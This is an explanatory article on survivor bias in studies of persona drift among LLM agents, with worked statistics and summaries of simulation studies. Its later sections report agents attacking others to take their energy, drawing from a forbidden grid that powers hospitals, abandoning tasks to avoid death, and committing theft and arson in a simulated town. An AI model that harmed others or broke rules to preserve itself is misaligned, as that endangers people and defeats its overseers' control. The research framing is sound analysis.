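# Survivor bias in studies of persona drift in LLM agents

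## What is persona drift, and how do agents leave a study of it?

Persona drift is a change over time in how an agent describes itself, answers questions or behaves, relative to the persona it started with. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers study drift by letting agents converse or live in a simulated world and measuring them at intervals. Agents often drop out of the results because they run out of a simulated resource, their program crashes, or the researcher excludes them from the analysis. Survivor bias is the error of treating results from the remaining agents as if they described all the agents that started. If the missing agents differed from the others, this error can make drift appear where no agent changed, or hide drift that took place. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MicroVerse*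 that death limits which agents a study can follow, but no published study of LLM agents appears to have measured the size of the resulting error. The statistical theory for handling it comes from medicine, demography and economics, and applying it to software takes some care.

An LLM on its own only continues text. To make an agent, a developer writes a program around the model that passes it a description of the situation, reads an action out of the reply, carries the action out and repeats. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of LLM agents in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) write that each agent is commonly a separate session of the model with its own prompt and added modules for memory, reflection, planning and communication. The persona is the part of the prompt that sets out who the agent should be. In *Stable Personas*,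 Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) define it as a specified configuration of characteristics, behaviour and goals that an LLM is instructed to embody. The personas in their experiments are people with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Other studies use desert traders, office workers or clients seeking advice.

Researchers want the persona to stay consistent because the agent represents a person. If a simulated beginner starts to answer like an expert halfway through a test of teaching software, the results no longer apply to beginners. One proposed cause of drift is that the opening prompt has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

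### What researchers measure as drift

Some agents can rewrite their own persona, and for them drift means edits to that self-description. Ng and colleagues give each agent a fixed initial profile and an editable copy, then compare the moral boundaries listed in the two. Such edits are easy to record, but they show only that the text has changed, and the agent may still act as it did before.

A different method is to ask the same questions again and again. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, generate long dialogues between two models, one playing a client with a persona and the other responding to it. They put probe questions about the client's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation begins, and repeat them as it goes on. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Drift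 at turn t is then

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ the answer at turn t, and E the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated answers score close to 1. Differences between conditions can be small on this scale. When Luo and Laban compared two ways of presenting the dialogue history to the model, the better one lowered average drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and the topic of the question.

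The formula measures distance but not direction, so an anxious client who grows calm and one who grows desperate can receive the same score. The distance also can't be negative, so random changes in wording raise the average instead of cancelling out. Luo and Laban reduced this problem in their comparison by turning off random sampling. Finally, the formula measures distance from the first answer rather than from the written persona, so a client that misreads its role from the start and sticks to the misreading shows no drift.

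Repeated questions can change what they measure, because each question and answer becomes part of the history that the model reads next. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long programming sessions, avoids this by copying the session at a chosen step, asking the question in the copy, and then discarding the copy.

Drift can also mean changed behaviour, which a judge other than the agent has to assess. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which a simulated student with ADHD tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges read only the latest segment, without seeing the persona, and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. Averaging the judges' ratings for each symptom and adding them up gives a score between 0 and 54 at each of seven checkpoints.

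The choice of measure can decide whether a study finds drift. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used a questionnaire with a self-report form and an observer form, both scored from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of agents with strong symptoms barely changed, rising by 0.20 points on average, while observer ratings of the same group fell by 3.50. The agents still described the persona correctly but showed less of it. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) suggests that the observer ratings may instead have fallen because the later turns offered fewer occasions to display a symptom. In scripted conversations with prompts that called for relevant behaviour, the decline for strong personas in an educational setting was 97 per cent smaller, which gives this explanation some support, at least for those personas.

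### The average of a group and the change in an agent

Each of these measures gives an agent a score at a given time, and researchers usually plot the average score across agents against time. Readers may take the resulting line for the path of one typical agent. Psychologists have long distinguished differences between people from changes within a person. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, apply this distinction to 300 simulated employees rated on six successive workdays. Before relating a day's events to a persona's state, they subtract that persona's own average, so that a generally cheerful employee is not mistaken for one who had a good day.

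Some notation makes the distinction exact. Let Y₀ be an agent's starting score and Yₜ its score at a later time t. The within-agent change is D = Yₜ − Y₀. Let S equal 1 if the agent is still in the measured sample at time t and 0 if it has left. (SPASM's distance already compares an answer with the first one, so it takes the place of D and not of Y.) Writing "avg" for an average and a vertical bar for "among agents with", the movement in the plotted line splits into two parts:

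avg(Yₜ | S = 1) − avg(Y₀) = avg(D | S = 1) + [avg(Y₀ | S = 1) − avg(Y₀)]

The first term on the right is the change in the agents that stayed. The bracket is the composition effect, a shift in the average caused only by which agents remain.

Suppose four agents start with caution scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. The two least cautious agents leave the study. The other two each become one point less cautious and end at 5 and 7, an average of 6. The plotted average rises by one point even though both remaining agents' scores fell by one. The within-agent change is −1 and the composition effect is +2, for a total of +1.

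Following the same agents from start to finish removes the composition effect, but it doesn't show what happened to the two that left. If those two had kept running unobserved and each had become two points more cautious, the average change across all four would be +0.5, and the survivors' −1 would have the wrong sign.

Survivor bias does not arise when no agent leaves the study. Leins and colleagues report 8,400 checkpoint scores, exactly seven for each of their 1,200 conversations, so every point on an average line in their data is based on the same conversations. This is possible because the conversations, though open, all have a fixed length of 28 turns. In open-ended worlds, agents can fail and drop out, so later averages can be based on fewer agents than earlier ones.

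### How agents leave

Attrition is any loss of agents from the measured sample, whatever the cause. Published experiments with LLM agents provide for at least seven kinds.

- Death from lack of resources: in MicroVerse, an agent whose water reaches zero dies permanently.
- Reversible deactivation: Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charge agents energy for the text they generate, and an agent with none left shuts down until another agent donates some.
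- Removal by vote: the rules of the simulated town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, built allow its residents to vote an agent out of existence.
- Ending one's own episode: SPASM includes a detector that closes a conversation once the client expresses thanks or says goodbye.
- Exhausted context or budget: a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a study can spend only so much money; Vaid and Whillans built automatic budget halts into their system.
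- Crashed runs: Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues lost 0.77 per cent of runs in one experiment and 2.14 per cent in another to broken connections and to questionnaire output that their software could not parse.
- Exclusion by the analyst: Vaid and Whillans ran 36 models and analysed the 34 that produced complete records.

These exits carry different risks of bias. A dropped network connection has little to do with an agent's persona, so losing a few runs that way mostly reduces precision. Running out of water may depend heavily on whether the persona shares or hoards. Saying goodbye is part of the behaviour under study. If talkative clients stay longer, a drift curve at turn 20 describes mainly talkative clients. Unreadable output is harder to classify. A model that has stopped following the required format may also have stopped following its role, in which case a crash that looks technical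 removes the runs in which drift was worst.

The unit that leaves a study can also vary, from a single agent to an entire model. When an agent starves, the simulation continues without it, and the other agents may then find more water or lose a trading partner. When Vaid and Whillans excluded two models, they also removed each model's ratings of the simulated employees.

A sample does not always shrink steadily, either. In the longer experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the number of usable self-reports was 1,343 at turn 6, 1,341 at turn 12 and 1,370 at turn 18. These differences are too small to matter much in that experiment, but the three averages still do not cover exactly the same conversations.

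### Dropout and truncation by death

The statistical analysis depends most on whether the missing score exists. Dropout is attrition in which the agent still exists and could be measured, but is not, so the missing Yₜ has a value that nobody knows. For example, a questionnaire is unreadable when the model answered it but the software failed to turn the answer into a number. Somebody could still repair the file or ask the questions again.

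Truncation by death is attrition in which the agent has stopped acting, so its later behaviour is undefined. For example, an agent that runs out of water at step 40 of a 300-step simulation has no behaviour at step 200, recorded or unrecorded. Asking how it would have behaved then means asking about a different run, in which it found water. The term comes from medical statistics. In a trial of a treatment's effect on quality of life, for instance, some patients may die before the follow-up interview, and their quality of life at that point is undefined rather than low or unrecorded.

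The medical idea carries over with two complications. The first is that a program's rules define "death" in a simulation. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" by analogy, for agents that exhaust their budget and cease to operate, and in their simulation a donation can reverse the shutdown. An agent that shuts down on day 10 and receives a donation on day 15 has a gap in its record. If no donation ever comes, its record ends on day 10. On day 12, nobody can tell which will happen.

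The other complication is that a researcher can often keep a dead agent's files, whereas a dead patient leaves no copy. The saved profile and memory could in principle be loaded back into the model to answer a probe question, much as ContextEcho questions a copy of a running session. This makes death less clear-cut when drift is measured by questions than when it is measured by behaviour. But an agent that died at step 40 would still answer as it stood at step 40, because nothing has happened to it since. Entering that answer as its score for step 200 assumes that the agent would not have changed in the meantime.

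### Where the idea of survivor bias comes from

The textbook case of survivor bias dates from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University, worked on how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that came back. If returning bombers have few holes around the engines, it is probably because bombers hit there rarely returned, so inspectors couldn't examine them. Inspectors who overlooked the missing aircraft might conclude instead that enemy fire rarely strikes the engines.

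Mutual funds are another standard case of survivor bias. Funds with poor returns tend to close or merge into better ones, so a database that lists only the funds still open overstates how well funds as a whole have done, even if every figure in it is correct. Economists who studied the problem added the closed funds back to the data and recalculated the averages.

The holes in the lost bombers existed but couldn't be examined, like the scores of agents that drop out of a study. A closed fund is more like an agent that dies, because it has returns up to its last day and none afterwards. Adding its history back corrects the data for the years in which it operated, but not for the years that follow. In the notation above, survivor bias means using avg(D | S = 1), the average change among agents still present, as if it were avg(D), the average change among all agents that started. After dropout,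 avg(D) still has a definite value that the study has failed to observe, but after deaths it has no value until the researcher defines the change for a dead agent.

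## Which agents survive a simulation?

Losing agents during a run can bias a measurement of drift, and the size of the bias depends on why some agents last longer than others. An agent may last because of a trait it had from the start, such as the model it runs on, because of something it did during the run, such as attacking a neighbour, or because of luck, such as starting next to a food source. If only fixed traits matter, the later averages describe a different mix of agents, but a researcher who recorded the traits at the start can see how the mix has changed. Behaviour that changes during the run is harder to deal with, because the change that keeps an agent alive may be the one the study is trying to measure. Luck biases the measurement least, as long as the lucky event affects only the agent's survival.

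### Fixed traits

The clearest evidence that a fixed trait can determine whether an agent survives comes from the Energy Society, a simulation by Hansen and colleagues in which agents use up energy by generating text. Five agents, each running on a different model, take part in up to 30 rounds. Three of the models have about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the other two have about 8 and 9 billion. In each round, the agents recommend actions to one another, and then each attempts a job, donates energy or stays idle. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward.

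Each call to a model costs

C = k · T · S^α

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates, including its reasoning, S is its size in billions of parameters, and k is a constant, 0.015. In most of the experiments α is 0.5, so the price of a token rises with the square root of the model's size. A model with 9 billion parameters then pays 1.5 times as much per token as one with 4 billion.

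Hansen and colleagues ran each version of the simulation five times, using the same five random seeds so that the same jobs came up. They prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Model | Energy spent per round (competitive) | Energy earned per unit spent (competitive) | Rounds active (competitive) | Rounds active (cooperative) | Donations as share of actions (cooperative) |
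|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 126.9 | 1.39 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 104.1 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 140.2 | 1.42 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 329.9 | 0.55 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 451.1 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

In the competitive version, the three small models never shut down and the two larger ones shut down in every run. The larger models paid more per token, but they also wrote more. Dividing each agent's energy use by its price per token gives about 10,000 tokens a round for the 9-billion model and between 3,500 and 4,700 for the small ones. (This ignores a flat fee for idling, which is too small to matter here.)

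In another experiment, Hansen and colleagues set α to 0, so that every model paid the same price per token. The same division then gives almost the same token counts as before, within 6 per cent for all five models. How much a model writes therefore looks like a stable trait, at least in the competitive version. But with the new prices, no agent shut down in either version, however much it wrote, and none donated anything. The change also halved the price for the small models, so the experiment can't show whether lower prices or equal prices mattered more.

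The loss of the two larger models has a big effect on the group average. Suppose that each agent spends its reported competitive average in every round in which it is active. With all five agents present, average spending is

(126.9 + 104.1 + 140.2 + 329.9 + 451.1) / 5 = 230.4 units a round.

The average for the remaining agents is 175.3 after the 9-billion model shuts down, leaving four, and 123.7 after the 8-billion model shuts down too, leaving three. Spending per active agent has then fallen by 46 per cent overall, although the calculation holds each agent's spending constant. Someone who saw only the plotted average might conclude that the agents had learned to be brief to survive. These figures are calculated from the published averages, and Hansen and colleagues report no such curve. Their agents may also have changed their spending from round to round, which the averages would not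 show.

The study has only one copy of each model, so it can't fully separate size from other differences between models. Within the same family, the larger of the two Qwen3.5 models wrote about twice as much as the smaller. Unlike the agents in MicroVerse, these agents have no written personas. A persona that makes an agent long-winded could plausibly have the same effect under these rules as a long-winded model, but the Energy Society doesn't test this.

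### Behaviour during the run

In the cooperative version, an agent's choices can shorten its time in action. The small models began to donate, mostly to agents that had shut down. Over five runs, the 8-billion-parameter model received 28 donations and the 9-billion-parameter model 31, while no other agent received more than three. The donations revived these larger models and raised their average time in action to 19.2 and 10.4 rounds. When a larger model returns, the group's average spending also rises again, even though no agent has become more talkative.

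The agents that donated more shut down in more runs. Gemma4-E4B, which spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, shut down at least once in two of the five runs. Qwen3.5-4B donated in 9 per cent of its actions and shut down in one run, and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B donated in 3 per cent and never shut down. Three agents on three different models are too few to establish a trend. Comparing Gemma with itself is more telling, because the same model facing the same jobs never shut down when its instructions were competitive. In a study of generosity in such a world, the most generous agents would be the most likely to be missing at the end.

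Agents can also survive by harming others. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy with others nearby or kill them and take their energy. The prompt describes these rules but sets no goal.

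In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps, or up to twice that if it takes the other's energy at the start. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. These percentages are rough, since they are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may act differently.

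A model's attack rate can also depend on the prompt. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. If one sentence can change behaviour that much, a long history of hunger and threats might too. An agent that becomes aggressive under pressure could then outlive one that keeps its peaceful persona.

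In their other test, Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to fetch treasure to the north and warned it that the poison on the way would kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in every trial. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in a third of trials, although they had always obeyed when the path was safe. The study doesn't report how many agents of each model died. But if the poison kills as described, the survivors are mainly agents that gave up on the task. A researcher who measured obedience among the survivors would find very little, even though three of the models had obeyed in every trial.

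Moral rules can put an agent at a similar disadvantage. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns. In the version with the fewest resources, each copy starts with 10 units of power and needs 12.5. A shared battery holds another 10 units, so all four can survive if each takes 2.5. The agents can also draw 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid, though they are warned in the prompt that this takes power from hospitals and homes. Using the grid once gives an agent enough power to last to the end.

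Mohammadi and Yavari found that the models that behaved ethically survived only about half the time. A researcher who combined runs from many models and looked only at the last turn would therefore miss some of the agents that had refused to harm anyone. But refusing the grid can't fully explain why agents died, because equal shares of the battery would have saved everyone. Mohammadi and Yavari also write that the most exploitative models fell short of the survival goal too.

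Some simulations add agents as well as losing them. Masumori and Ikegami let agents use 150 units of energy to reproduce, and in a 200-step run with plenty of food, the population grew exponentially. An agent born at step 100 has no score from step 0, so a study can measure its within-agent change only from birth. If agents that hoard energy reproduce later than agents that don't, births can also change the mix of the population without any agent changing.

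### Luck

Identical agents can have different outcomes. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, four agents start with the same model, instructions and amount of power. Each may draw up to 5 units from the battery in one turn, so the first two to reach it can empty it and leave the other two short. Which agents get there first may depend on small random differences in their replies.

Agents that survive by this kind of luck are not unusual at the start, but the luck can affect what happens to them later. The copies that reached the battery have ample power for the rest of the run, while the others run critically low before they shut down. If scarcity causes drift, the survivors will have drifted less than the others would have if they had kept running. A study of drift can therefore ignore luck only if the lucky event has no influence on later behaviour.

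Repeating a run helps separate luck from traits. In the competitive Energy Society, the 9-billion model lasted 5.2 rounds with a standard deviation of 1.6, so it failed early every time. The 8-billion model lasted 14.0 rounds with a standard deviation of 9.5. It always shut down, but the timing varied widely with the jobs it drew and how well it answered them. When Hansen and colleagues removed the agents' memory of past rounds, the agents chose harder jobs and chance played a larger part. In these runs, Gemma4-E4B shut down in one of the five competitive runs after a series of failures, and the 8-billion model survived one run to the end.

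Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied traits and luck together. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet start at random positions on a grid of 81 cells. Each has 30 points spread over six attributes, including strength, which improves gathering, and speed, which can let an agent move two cells at a time. Each turn, every agent uses up a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, and dies if it has none left. Raising the upkeep makes the world harsher.

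Few agents survived to the end at any upkeep level. Of 16 agents, three survived one run with an upkeep of 2, and four survived another. Two survived at an upkeep of 4, two at 5, one at 6 and one at 7. Any average taken at the end of these runs therefore describes at most a quarter of the original agents.

The food supply explains some of the deaths. The grid's eight food sources each produce 3 units a turn, 24 in total. Once the agents have used up their initial stores, this can support at most 12 agents at an upkeep of 2 and three at an upkeep of 7. At the higher upkeep levels, most of the group had to die if the run lasted long enough. At the lowest level, there was enough food for many more agents than survived, and the 76 and 85 attacks in those two runs may account for part of the difference.

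The survivor counts don't show whether agents survived because they were strong or fast, or because they started near food. The two runs at an upkeep of 2 ended with similar numbers of survivors, but different kinds of agent may have survived in each. Pasichnyk ran the other upkeep levels only once each, so the results can't distinguish a trait that helps survival from a good starting position.

These deaths also affected Pasichnyk's measure of entropy, which is higher when agents spread their actions more evenly over the available types. The study treats higher entropy as a sign of complex behaviour. Entropy rose from 0.764 in one of the runs at an upkeep of 2 to 0.892 at an upkeep of 7. Pasichnyk attributes the rise to the small number of actions in the harshest run, 201 compared with 648, rather than to richer behaviour under extreme pressure. However, a small sample on its own tends to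 lower an entropy estimate, so the more likely cause is which actions were counted. Survivors in the milder run had 60 turns to settle into a routine of gathering food, while the harsh run ended after 20 turns, before such a routine could dominate the total.

### Long sessions without deaths

Agents in everyday use don't starve, but a similar kind of selection may decide which of their sessions become long enough to study. The main session in *ContextEcho* has 1,242 user turns, in which the programming agent took 9,643 steps. It comes from a collection of 57 sessions that 29 people donated. Together these contain 12,210 user turns, an average of about 214 per session, and they range from 28 turns to 2,484. The main session is almost six times as long as the average. (The longest is exactly twice 1,242 turns, so the two figures may count turns differently, and the main session may itself be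 the longest.)

A session grows long only if someone keeps using it. People stop when the work is finished, and they may also stop when the agent becomes unhelpful, since opening a new session is easy. Long sessions therefore probably involve larger projects, more patient users and agents that worked well enough to keep using. Donors also choose which sessions to share, and *ContextEcho* acknowledges that its donors come disproportionately from one professional network.

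This could bias a measurement of drift in either direction. The benchmark counts an answer as drifted when the model, for example, names a favourite programming language instead of saying it has no preferences. Long sessions would show too little drift if users who dislike such answers leave early, and too much if users who enjoy them stay longer.

In most of the benchmark, the models under test only read the transcript of a session and then answer questions, so their own drift can't have ended the session. Any selection happened earlier, during the original agent's session with its user. The results therefore show how models respond to transcripts that somebody kept extending, but not how often a session with another model would have lasted as long.

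For the full collection, the researchers took measurements at ten evenly spaced points in each session, so the average at each point includes every session. But the last point falls near turn 28 in the shortest session and near turn 2,484 in the longest. An average at turn 1,000 would still include only the few sessions that lasted that long.

Drift in these sessions appears early and does not build up. The researchers score answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they match the usual assistant manner, and compare answers given after a real session with answers given after meaningless text of the same length. On average, the gap between the two scores was 0.041 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. In the main session, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Because even short sessions last long enough to show drift, researchers could directly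 test whether users' decisions to continue depend on it by checking whether sessions with more early drift ended sooner.

The benchmark also gives a small example of how missing answers can affect a result. At 25 points in the main session, the researchers asked three models for the next tool call, an instruction to run an outside program. They compared the models' accuracy after reading text from the real session and after reading text from an unrelated one. The main analysis keeps a point only if both versions produced a readable call, which left 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 each for Mistral Small and Kimi K2.6. The real session improved accuracy by 0.147, 0.189 and 0.216 respectively. When the researchers counted unreadable calls as zero, the improvements shrank to 0.105, 0.070 and 0.139, a drop of more than half for Mistral Small, and only the result for Kimi K2.6 remained statistically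 significant. The missing items here are single answers rather than whole agents, and zero is only one way to score them.

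## How can selection on survival create drift or hide it?

Selection can distort measured drift in two ways. The agents that leave may have had unusually high or low scores at the start, or they may have changed in an unusual way before leaving. Simple algebra gives the exact size of both errors. These errors also affect comparisons between simulations, including the crime figures from Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues' simulated town.

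### The size of the error

The algebra uses covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Let X be any number attached to each agent, and let S again be 1 for agents that stay and 0 for agents that leave. Then

Cov(S, X) = avg(S · X) − avg(S) · avg(X)

Agents that left contribute nothing to avg(S · X), because their S is 0. It therefore equals P(S = 1) · avg(X | S = 1), where P(S = 1) is the share of agents that stayed. That share is also the average of S. Putting both into the formula and dividing by P(S = 1) gives

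avg(X | S = 1) − avg(X) = Cov(S, X) / P(S = 1)

The left side is the gap between the survivors' average and everyone's average. If X is the starting score Y₀, the gap is the composition effect. The movement in a plotted average is the composition effect plus the survivors' average change, so

avg(Yₜ | S = 1) − avg(Y₀) = Cov(S, Y₀) / P(S = 1) + avg(D | S = 1)

If X is the within-agent change D, the same rule gives

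avg(D | S = 1) = avg(D) + Cov(S, D) / P(S = 1)

The survivors' average change is therefore everyone's average change plus an error, which is zero only if survival and change are uncorrelated. D must have a value for every agent, including those about to die, so it has to measure change up to just before the deaths. Later changes happen only to survivors, and a researcher has to add them separately. When agents die at different times, the researcher can repeat the calculation for each round of deaths.

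The error in the survivors' average change can also be written without a covariance:

error = share of agents lost × (survivors' average change − lost agents' average change)

This version makes it easy to judge whether attrition matters. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues lost 2.14 per cent of runs in one of their experiments with simulated ADHD personas. Suppose the lost runs had drifted 10 points more than the others, on a scale that ends at 36. The error would be only 0.2 points, far less than the 3.50-point fall they reported for strong personas. In a world that loses seven of its ten agents, the same difference produces an error of 7 points.

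The formula for the plotted average is a special case of an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970 in *Selection and Covariance*. Price wanted to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is the trait and w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, then

change in avg(z) = Cov(w, z) / avg(w) + avg(w · Δz) / avg(w)

where Δz is the difference between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. To apply this to a simulation without births, replace "number of offspring" with "still present or not", so that w becomes S and Δz becomes D. The first term is then the composition effect, and the second is the average change among survivors.

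Price's second term includes only individuals that survive or leave descendants. In a simulation, it therefore leaves out any change in agents that died, so the calculation also needs the covariance between S and D. In worlds where agents reproduce, w can be greater than 1, and an agent with many descendants counts several times. The equation holds for any set of numbers, whatever caused the deaths, so it can be used to measure selection but not to find its cause.

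### Four examples with 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents, 50 in group A and 50 in group B, are each scored from 0 to 100 on concern for others. Food runs short, and agents that care more about others give more of it away, so only 10 agents from group A survive, compared with 40 from group B. The deaths are the same in all four examples below, which differ only in the agents' starting scores and how those scores change.

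| Example | Starting scores (A, B) | Change before the deaths (A, B) | Survivors' change after the deaths | Plotted average | Survivors' total average change | Average change of all 100 before the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 80, 20 | 0, 0 | 0 | 50 → 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Survivors become kinder | 80, 20 | 0, 0 | +18 | 50 → 50 | +18 | 0 |
| The groups move apart | 50, 50 | +10, −10 | 0 | 50 → 44 | −6 | 0 |
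| Only group A becomes kinder | 50, 50 | +20, 0 | 0 | 50 → 54 | +4 | +10 |

When no agent's score changes, the survivors are ten agents at 80 and forty at 20, with an average of 32. The covariance between survival and starting score is −9. Dividing it by the survival share of 0.5 gives −18, which is the entire fall from the starting average of 50. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that hardship had made the agents selfish. The same calculation applies to the Energy Society, where average spending fell while each agent's spending stayed constant.

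Long studies of people show this effect too. Brilleman, Pachana and Dobson (2010), in *The impact of attrition on the representativeness of cohort studies*, examined an Australian health study that began in 1996 with 12,432 women in their early seventies. By 2008, 28.4 per cent had died and 26.9 per cent were alive but had stopped taking part. Over about ten years, the share of participants born in a non-English-speaking country fell from 12.1 to 9.4 per cent, although no woman's country of birth had changed and the share in the national population of the same age had risen slightly, from 16.0 to 16.6 per cent. Women born in non-English-speaking countries were no more likely to die than those born in Australia, but they had about twice the odds of withdrawing or losing touch with the study.

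Small differences in risk can, over time, greatly change who remains in a study. Brilleman and colleagues give a formula for the share of people with a fixed trait after each period of a study. Suppose that a quarter of participants have the trait, and that each year 20 per cent of them die, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. By this formula, the share with the trait falls to about 9 per cent after ten years. If people with the trait also drop out at 20 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for everyone else, it falls to about 3 per cent. An agent simulation can have hundreds of steps, so a much smaller difference in risk per step could change the group just as much.

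In the example where survivors become kinder, the deaths lower the average by 18 points and the survivors' later change raises it by 18. The plotted average ends where it started, so a study that relied on it would report a stable group even though every surviving agent had changed by 18 points. That change can't be compared with a figure for all 100 agents, because half of them died before it began.

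Following the same agents from start to finish gives the correct result in both examples, a change of 0 when no agent changes and +18 when the survivors become kinder.

Measuring each survivor's change from its own starting score does not remove the bias when the groups move apart. Suppose everyone starts at 50, so there is no composition effect to remove. Group A rises to 60 and group B falls to 40, which leaves the average for all 100 agents at 50. Ten agents from group A and forty from group B survive, so the survivors' average change is −6, even though each has a complete and accurate record. The error equals the covariance between survival and change (−3) divided by the share of agents that survive (0.5).

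When only group A becomes kinder, the survivors' average change has the right sign but is too small. The 100 agents rose by an average of 10 points before the deaths, but the survivors rose by only 4. Selection can also hide the change completely. If group A rises by 20 points and group B falls by 5, the average change is +7.5 for all 100 agents but 0 for the survivors.

A common check for bias compares the starting scores of agents that left with those of agents that stayed. In the last two examples, this check finds no difference because every agent started at 50. Because the check tests only for selection on starting scores, it can miss selection on how agents changed. To detect that, a researcher needs a score for each agent from shortly before it died.

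These examples use large differences in survival to make the arithmetic easy to follow. In a real simulation the errors could be much smaller, and the error from starting scores could partly cancel the error from changes. Nobody appears to have measured either covariance in a published study of LLM agents.

### Comparing two conditions

Comparing two conditions, such as a world with plenty of food and a world with little, may not remove survivor bias. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the bias only if it is the same in both worlds. Randomly assigning agents to the worlds makes the two groups similar at the start, on average, but researchers measure drift at the end, among survivors, and different kinds of agent may have survived in each world.

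Herbert, Kasza and Bø (2018), in *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up*, explain this with an imaginary medical trial. Doctors randomly assign people with severe knee arthritis to surgery or non-surgical treatment, and measure their pain a year later. Suppose surgery carries a higher risk of death, especially for patients in poor health, who also tend to have more pain. Some of these patients die in the surgery group, while similar patients in the other group live and report their pain. The survivors of surgery may then report less pain on average than the other group, even if the operation did not reduce their pain.

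The same can happen with agents. Suppose a researcher puts 100 agents in each world, and half of each group are impressionable. Impressionable agents lose 20 points of concern for others in either world, and the other agents do not change. In the world with plenty of food, all 100 agents survive, and their average change is −10. In the world with little food, impressionable agents soon stop sharing, so 40 of them survive, compared with 10 of the others. The survivors' average change is −16. Scarcity appears to have caused 6 points of drift, although every agent would have changed by the same amount in either world.

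Epidemiologists call this conditioning on a common effect. In the example, the food supply and the agent's character both affect survival. Random assignment makes these two causes unrelated among the agents that start, but they are related among survivors, because 80 per cent of survivors in the poor world are impressionable, compared with 50 per cent in the rich one. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (2004), Miguel Hernán and colleagues argued that many biases with separate names have this structure, including the bias from patients who drop out of a study.

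The problem can occur even when the two worlds have similar survival rates. Suppose each world starts with 50 agents whose scores stay at 80 and 50 whose scores stay at 20. One world kills 25 of the agents at 80, and the other kills 25 of the agents at 20. Both end with 75 survivors, but the survivors' average scores are 40 and 60. Measuring each agent's change from its own starting score would correct this comparison, since every change is 0, but not the comparison involving impressionable agents, because they differ from the others in how they change.

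According to Herbert and colleagues, the problem arises if the treatment affects survival and some characteristic affects both survival and the outcome. If the food supply doesn't affect which agents survive, the same kinds of agent remain in both worlds. The measured difference between the worlds is then correct for the survivors, although it may be wrong for the agents that died. The comparison also holds if the traits that help agents survive are unrelated to drift. A researcher who recorded the relevant traits could try to correct for them, for example by weighting the survivors, but one such trait, impressionability, may not be visible until an agent has begun to change.

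Survival itself does not have this problem. Every agent that starts either survives or doesn't, so a researcher can compare the number of survivors across conditions without leaving out any agents.

### Crime in Emergence World

Emergence World shows how hard it can be to tell whether agents changed their behaviour or the group's membership changed. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each starting with the same ten characters in the same roles, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator. In four worlds, one model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, mixed world, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast each ran three agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini each ran two.

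Agents lose energy constantly and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits, which agents can win in grant competitions, receive from others or steal. Agents can also vote to remove one another permanently. The rules forbid punching, theft and arson, but the software provides tools for all three.

Under these rules, crime could help or harm an agent's chances of survival. A thief gains credits that pay for energy, while an arsonist may provoke the others into voting to remove it. The covariance between survival and violence could therefore be positive or negative, and it could change sign during a run.

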